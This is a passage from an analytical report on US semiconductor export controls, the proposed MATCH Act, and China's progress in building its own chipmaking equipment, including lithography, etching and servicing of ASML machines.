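European governments have defeated an American rule of this kind before. In the early 1980s, Western European companies had contracts to supply a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration opposed the pipeline because it would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and make American allies depend on Soviet gas.

After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American firms from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric could no longer provide rotors, the spinning cores of gas turbines, to the British, Italian and West German firms that were building turbines for a Soviet gas pipeline. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a licence to make the same rotors.

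On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The extended ban applied to contracts they had already signed.

The allies refused to accept the American rule. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to ship its compressors. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several firms from obeying the rule. In September a court in The Hague ordered an American-owned Dutch company to deliver seismic instruments bound for the Soviet Union, because it found no basis for American jurisdiction over the sale.

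Washington penalised firms that shipped despite the ban, but Reagan lifted it on 13 November, less than five months after extending it. He announced that the allies had agreed to work on tighter controls over strategic trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied being party to any such agreement. The pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

The MATCH Act raises much the same legal dispute as the 1982 ban. In both cases the United States claims authority over another country's exports because they depend on American technology, and companies may have to choose which government to disobey. Both measures also disrupt existing business, since the 1982 ban covered signed contracts and the MATCH Act would restrict the servicing of machines that Chinese fabs already own. The EU is now better equipped to respond. A 1996 regulation lets it forbid European firms to comply with certain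 foreign laws, and a 2023 regulation allows trade measures against a country that tries to coerce an EU state.

But European governments wanted the pipeline, whereas the Dutch already bar sales of the most advanced machines to China and disagree with Washington about how much further to go. Reagan had also weakened his case by ending an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, while American toolmakers already face stricter rules than ASML does. The Dutch could still point out that Washington lets Nvidia, the American chip designer, sell some AI chips to China case by case, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

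The United States also has more leverage over the technology than it did in 1982. A French factory could already make the rotors by then, so Washington could only try to forbid their sale, whereas ASML needs a continuing supply of American parts. But American chipmakers need ASML's machines, so a long dispute would hurt both sides.

Reagan could also end the dispute quickly because he had made the rule himself. Under the MATCH Act, officials would have to extend the controls, and during the law's five-year term only Congress could repeal that duty. This makes the threat more credible but would make a compromise like the one in November 1982 harder to reach.

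### The bill's place in the defence package

The sponsors have tried to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July it was one of three chip measures in the debate over that bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), and many technology companies opposed all three. Of the other two, one would give Congress power over exports of advanced AI chips, and the other would require firms to track their AI chips.

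Support for the MATCH Act grew in November after reports about ties between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress he had not shared sensitive information. The controversy concerns chips rather than the machines that make them, so it adds little to the case for the act, but it made Congress more willing to restrict chip technology in general.

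On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and said it might slip into 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time.

House Republicans made that suggestion out of date on 8 December, when they released the text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which included the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week. The Senate would also have to pass the bill before the president could sign it.

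A delay is therefore still possible. Bills that have not become law lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the MATCH Act in a Congress where Republicans will no longer control both houses. Sjoerdsma cut short a trade mission in the Gulf to spend 9 and 10 December in Washington, where he planned to ask for changes to the bill.

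## Chinese-made substitutes for foreign chipmaking equipment

*China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research firm Bernstein, estimates that Chinese toolmakers sold about $11 billion of chipmaking equipment at home in 2025, 49 percent more than the year before. The new supplier is therefore also the buyer the group wants to refuse, a problem the older regimes seldom faced. When France joined the nuclear suppliers and Russia joined the missile regime, each group could at least hope for restraint in return for membership. If China joined a group that controls chipmaking equipment, it would gain a say over the controls against itself, as Pakistan would if it joined the nuclear group, and Chinese toolmakers would still supply Chinese fabs.

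Buyers who were refused a technology have built their own substitutes before. India began developing its own cryogenic rocket engine after Russia agreed in 1993 to withhold the know-how. India needed only a few engines, but China is the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment, so its toolmakers can grow on domestic orders alone.

The other suppliers can still slow Chinese toolmakers by refusing them parts, or keep their lead by improving their own machines. That is enough for a government that wants to stay ahead in AI and can tolerate China building lithography machines comparable to those of 2008, but not for one that wants to keep chips out of Chinese weapons, since many weapons work well with older chips.

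### How much of its equipment China makes

Lin and colleagues put Chinese firms' share of China's equipment purchases at 21 percent in 2025, up from 16 percent in 2024. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2 percent for 2025. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) reports the Chinese industry association's much higher figure of 35 percent, up ten points in a year.

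The association may count the number of machines rather than their value, or include simpler equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* describes the 35 percent as a share of equipment in use at Chinese fabs. That is hard to believe, because fabs keep machines for many years and bought far fewer Chinese ones in the past. The two lower estimates agree closely and are probably a better guide to spending.

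Forecasts differ more. Lin and colleagues at Bernstein expect 43 percent by 2028, while Yole expects 39 percent by 2030. Bernstein recommends shares in three Chinese toolmakers, so its readers want reasons to expect growth, but its forecast also draws on orders the firms have already received.

### Etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection

Progress varies greatly between tools. The table combines Bernstein's estimates with the industry association's figures. The estimates come from a second *China Semicap* report, which Lin and colleagues published six days after the first, and the association's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

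| Tool | Leading Chinese firms | Share of Chinese purchases in 2025 (Bernstein) | Share in 2025 (industry association) | Growth in Chinese firms' sales in 2025 (Bernstein) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | AMEC, Naura | 31% | Over 40% | 37% |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech | 27% | Over 40% | 67% |
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | – | – | 8% |
| Inspection and measurement | Skyverse, Wuhan Jingce | 10% | 25% | 63% |
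| Lithography | SMEE, Aishengna | Among the lowest | 18% | Little progress |

AMEC and Naura together account for about 95 percent of Chinese firms' sales of etching equipment. Naura also sells deposition, heating and cleaning equipment. It took in 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020.

ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level advanced chips require. But they may process fewer wafers an hour, and Chinese firms could not quickly build enough of them to replace Tokyo Electron's machines. Lin and colleagues find that Chinese tools still trail foreign ones in yield (the share of chips that work) and in how long they run without stopping. For older chips, though, some Chinese tools now perform about as well as foreign ones and cost about 20 percent less.

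ChinaTalk's judgement seems too generous for some deposition tools. Naura has 10 percent of the world market for physical vapour deposition, which coats wafers with vaporised metal and other materials. But the most advanced chips also need atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. CSET found that Chinese firms had less than 1 percent of the atomic layer deposition market in 2024.

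Cleaning tools are among the most mature Chinese-made chipmaking equipment, and for older chips they often match foreign tools. Their sales grew by 8 percent in 2025, which Lin and colleagues call surprisingly slow. ACM Research, which does most of its business through a Shanghai subsidiary, had revenue of $901 million that year and expects up to $1.18 billion in 2026, so the slowdown may be temporary.

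Inspection tools, which fabs need to find and fix defects, are harder to replace. KLA, the American leader, faced so little Chinese competition that its sales in China grew by 28 percent a year between 2018 and 2024. In December 2024 the United States put a newer rival, SiCarrier, a Shenzhen firm with links to Huawei, on the Entity List. SiCarrier displayed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, measurement and testing in March 2025, and by September it reportedly had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan.

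In March 2026, however, the heads of Naura and the memory-chip maker YMTC, with a co-founder of the chipmaker SMIC, described China's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and called for mergers.

### Immersion DUV machines on trial

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build advanced lithography machines since 2002. Its main success has been in simpler machines, many of which are used to package finished chips. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports negligible sales of SMEE's DUV machine for 90-nanometre chips. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker "has ever dared to activate such a machine" in its fab.

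The more advanced immersion machines now come from a newer company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan in capital. It has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with SiCarrier, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported the start of production in July 2026. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

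DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by the end of July and that Chinese fabs were starting to test them. ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year, so five is less than 4 percent of its annual output.

The gap in quality is harder to measure, because Aishengna has published no figures for speed or accuracy. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour and aligns each layer with the one below to within 2.5 nanometres. The Chinese machine reportedly suits 28-nanometre chips and could make 7-nanometre ones with repeated exposures. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier version, which SMIC began testing in 2025, to an ASML model from 2008. JP Morgan's analysts warned that a few machines prove little, because a commercial fab needs them to run reliably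 over thousands of wafers.

Aishengna also depends on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many of its critical components come from Japan and that supply delays held its 2026 output to about five machines. SMEE, by contrast, claimed in November that Chinese firms supply more than 90 percent of the key components in its chipmaking machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

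The two reports concern different companies' machines and could both be true. But even at 90 percent domestic content, any of the remaining imported components could be a choke point. Japan may therefore be able to slow China's progress on immersion machines by controlling exports of parts, even if it can no longer prevent China from designing the machines.

### The extreme ultraviolet prototype

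China also has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how former ASML engineers, some working under false names, reverse-engineered the company's machines in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen and completed the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces extreme ultraviolet light, but by September 2026 it had not made a working chip.

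Its biggest weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. The light source is another problem. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while the sources in ASML's production machines deliver about 600. A team under Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, uses a laser to turn a target into glowing plasma. This method converts 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into usable light, but a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent.

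The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to people close to the project. Salvaged parts are enough for one experimental machine, but building dozens requires regular suppliers.

ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. Chinese engineers should need less time, because they know which approach worked. For example, ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin droplets, so Chinese engineers can skip xenon.

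### Forecasts for Chinese lithography

The forecasts below seem to conflict, but they are about different achievements.

| Forecaster and date | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project, December 2025 | – | Working chips from the prototype in 2030 (official goal: 2028) |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Machines made entirely in China by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
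| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips between 2032 and 2038 | Large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips between 2037 and 2044 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production of machines between 2028 and 2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |

The UBS forecast comes from TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). It concerns how many machines China can build, while AI Futures addresses when chipmakers will use them to produce advanced chips in bulk. These can be many years apart. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006, 13 years before commercial production.

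AI Futures bases its dates on that history. It judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to ship a machine capable of 7-nanometre production, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, took three more to use such machines commercially. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 for a comparable Chinese machine and 2036 for its commercial use. A second method counts from the start of each country's industry and produces the wider range in the table.

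One company's history is weak evidence, and AI Futures lists reasons why China could be faster or slower. China can recruit ASML's staff, steal its designs and spend without expecting a profit. AI may also speed up the software and simulation work. But Chinese suppliers of optics and materials have much less experience than ASML's suppliers had. Chinese firms have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive chemicals that DUV machines need, so a Chinese machine might still depend on Japanese chemicals.

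Aishengna's deliveries came after the AI Futures forecast but do not refute it, which allowed for a 28-nanometre machine in 2027. A better test will be whether SMIC or another chipmaker uses Aishengna's machines for ordinary production.

### Keeping foreign machines running

Until then, China's advanced chips depend on the foreign machines it already owns. IO+ reports that more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are probably running in Chinese fabs. If the MATCH Act ended foreign servicing, the fabs would need their own engineers and parts.

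Finding engineers is the smaller problem for Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, so the engineers would still be there if the companies left, and fabs could hire them at higher pay. Some specialised repairs, though, require staff from the Netherlands or elsewhere.

Parts are harder to replace. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and the usual suppliers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply lasers and other parts of the light source. Fabs already buy wafer stages (the moving tables that hold the wafer), optical parts and sensors second-hand or from unauthorised makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Outside engineers have used such parts to upgrade older machines further than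 ASML is legally allowed to.

These repairs have limits. Asia Times cites a Chinese columnist who warns that removing a wafer stage without factory calibration can ruin an alignment that field engineers cannot easily restore.

Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the equipment covered by a servicing ban could stop working within a year, but the ChinaTalk writer doubts that the fabs would "screech to a halt". Fixing even some of the machines would slow the losses. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the fabs start with 300 machines and that each month 5 percent of those still working break down for lack of a part. After a year, 162 would be left if nobody could fix them, or 221 if local firms could fix half of the breakdowns. Even with those repairs, the fabs would lose 79 machines, almost four times the number that Aishengna plans to build in 2027.

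A servicing ban could also give Chinese engineers more reason to take ASML's machines apart and copy them. They are already doing some of this. Reuters describes a team of about 100 recent graduates who dismantle and reassemble lithography parts while cameras film their desks, and who earn a bonus for each part they reassemble. But dismantling more machines would leave China with fewer to make chips.

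### Whether controls speed up substitution

ASML, which wants to keep selling to China, was warning that export controls create Chinese competitors before Congress took up the MATCH Act. According to Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger*, Peter Wennink said when he ran the company that restrictions would motivate China to develop its own EUV machines. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, replies that Beijing will "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out.

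China was trying to replace foreign tools long before October 2022. A state research programme hired SMEE to build a DUV machine in 2002, and another followed in 2008 after the first fell short. The 2015 plan *Made in China 2025* included EUV among its goals. The state's main chip investment fund was investing in toolmakers by its second phase. In 2019, China began offering signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan to semiconductor experts working abroad.

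If the October 2022 controls had transformed the industry, purchasing data should show a break soon afterwards. The table gives Lin and colleagues' figures.

| Year | Equipment imports, billions of dollars | Chinese firms' share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.1 | 4% |
| 2019 | 11.9 | 4% |
| 2020 | 15.3 | 6% |
| 2021 | 23.8 | 8% |
| 2022 | 22.0 | 13% |
| 2023 | 31.5 | 14% |
| 2024 | 37.9 | 16% |
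| 2025 | 39.2 | 21% |

The share rose by five points in 2022. Chinese toolmakers usually record a sale about a year after the order, so most of the orders behind the 2022 sales came before the October rules. Some may have been a response to earlier American action, such as the restrictions on SMIC in December 2020. The share rose by only three points over the next two years, even though the controls were much stricter.

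The controls may still have had an effect. Chinese fabs were stocking up on foreign machines in 2023 and 2024, which held down Chinese toolmakers' share even as their sales grew quickly. Multiplying the shares by Bernstein's market totals suggests those sales grew by about 63 percent a year between 2017 and 2022 and 48 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. Growth normally slows as an industry gets larger, so nobody can tell from these figures alone how fast it would have grown without the controls.

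Individual companies offer better evidence. YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and TrendForce reports that it is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools. According to Lin and colleagues, chipmakers treated Chinese toolmakers as backups before the controls, because foreign machines let them start production sooner. Once the controls were in place, those making advanced chips risked having no supplier at all, so they opened their production lines to Chinese prototypes and helped to improve them.

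SMEE's history supports this explanation. Chinese chipmakers did not want its 90-nanometre machine while they could buy better ones from ASML or Nikon. SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion machine only after the Dutch had restricted ASML's best models. But chipmakers' interest is not enough to produce a good machine. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, longer than for most other equipment, and still has no commercial substitute.

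Some buyers turned to other foreign suppliers first. Between 2018 and 2024 Tokyo Electron's sales in China grew by 25 percent a year, compared with 15 percent at Lam and 12 percent at Applied Materials. Lin and colleagues conclude that Chinese fabs cared more about avoiding American suppliers than about buying Chinese. The pattern changed in 2025, when Lam's sales rose by 36 percent and Tokyo Electron's fell by 20 percent, probably because more of the spending was on advanced processors, where Lam is stronger.

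Subsidies and official targets also pushed fabs towards Chinese tools. The chipmaker Nexchip has said it can receive subsidies if Chinese tools make up more than half of its equipment for certain older chips, or 25 percent for 28- and 40-nanometre chips. Since the end of 2025, China has reportedly required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. TrendForce (2026) also reports a target of 70 percent for older types of chip by 2027. The government might have adopted these rules without American controls, but the controls made them easier to justify to chipmakers that preferred foreign machines.

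The controls therefore probably sped up substitution, most clearly in advanced chips and at companies that the US government named. ASML's argument is weaker for older chips, where China would have kept subsidising its own suppliers and a 20 percent lower price attracts buyers regardless of American policy. Selling more machines would not necessarily have been safer, because China would then have had more advanced chips sooner and more foreign machines to copy.

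### Replacement time for etching tools

The replacement formula from earlier can show how much this acceleration matters. Etching tools are the best example to use because Chinese firms already sell enough of them to measure. These firms met 31 percent of Chinese demand in 2025 and their sales grew by 37 percent, so K/N is 0.31 and g is 0.37. If their tools are as good as foreign ones (q = 1) and demand stays constant, full replacement takes 3.7 years.

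However, Lin and colleagues expect Chinese spending on all chipmaking equipment to rise by about 15 percent a year through 2028. The formula therefore has to use growth relative to the market, which means replacing 1 + g with 1.37 divided by 1.15.

| Assumptions | Years from 2025 | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Constant demand, equal quality | 3.7 | 2029 |
| Demand grows by 15% a year, equal quality | 6.7 | 2032 |
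| Demand grows by 15%, Chinese tools are worth 0.7 of a foreign one | 8.7 | 2034 |
| Demand grows by 15%, Chinese sales grow by only 25% | 14.0 | 2039 |

These dates are rough. Nobody has published a reliable value for q, and the 0.7 is a guess. The 31 percent is a share of spending. If Chinese tools cost 20 percent less than foreign ones, their share of machines would be about 36 percent, and replacement would come almost a year sooner. The average also hides difficult steps. A fab might buy nine of every ten etching tools from Chinese firms and still be unable to make advanced chips without the tenth.

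As in the earlier example, the result depends mostly on the growth rate, which is what the dispute over controls is about. If Chinese etching sales would have grown by only 25 percent a year without controls, then the controls have cut the replacement time from 14 years to less than seven. If they would have grown by 33 percent, the foreign suppliers have lost only about 16 months to the controls. The purchasing data are consistent with either growth rate.

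The calculation would mean very little for immersion lithography. Aishengna plans to go from five machines to 20, a growth rate of 300 percent that no company could sustain. Its machines also have not finished their trials, and if they fail, q is zero for commercial production.

### Chinese tools for other refused buyers

Chinese toolmakers have started to seek business abroad. AMEC wants to be among the world's leading equipment suppliers by 2035. It has installed more than 8,800 process chambers (the units in which a tool treats wafers) on over 220 production lines worldwide, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). In November 2026 another firm, Jiangsu HISIGK, prepared 14 simple lithography machines for delivery, some of them to a Japanese maker of tiny sensors. These machines, which do not compete with ASML's,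 print patterns with a mask that touches the wafer or sits just above it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *国产光刻机出海潮！海思光刻机11月集中交付* (2026).

Countries such as Russia or Iran, which many suppliers refuse, would be harder cases than Japan. Chinese tools less advanced than ASML's would be enough for them, because older chips can guide a missile or run a radio. They would not need many tools either. If a small fab required 50 etching chambers, that would be less than 1 percent of the number AMEC has installed. China can also make lithography machines for older chips. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan for a machine that prints features of 110 nanometres.

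For now, domestic demand probably limits such exports. Naura has orders into 2027, and a toolmaker with a long backlog has little reason to risk sanctions by selling to a small buyer. That could change if Chinese fabs stopped expanding and left the toolmakers with spare capacity. Firms already on the Entity List would also have less to lose from further American penalties, as was true of many of the Chinese companies that sold missile technology.

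China would then be another supplier outside the regime, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would have to ask it not to sell chipmaking equipment to Russia or Iran while they still restricted their own sales to China. Chinese officials could reasonably ask for access to ASML's machines in return. The three governments could offer something else, such as trade concessions, or try to stop the exports by withholding the foreign parts that Chinese tools still contain. But withholding parts will become less effective as Chinese firms learn to make them, so the three governments would have more bargaining power if they raised the issue before China had much equipment to spare.
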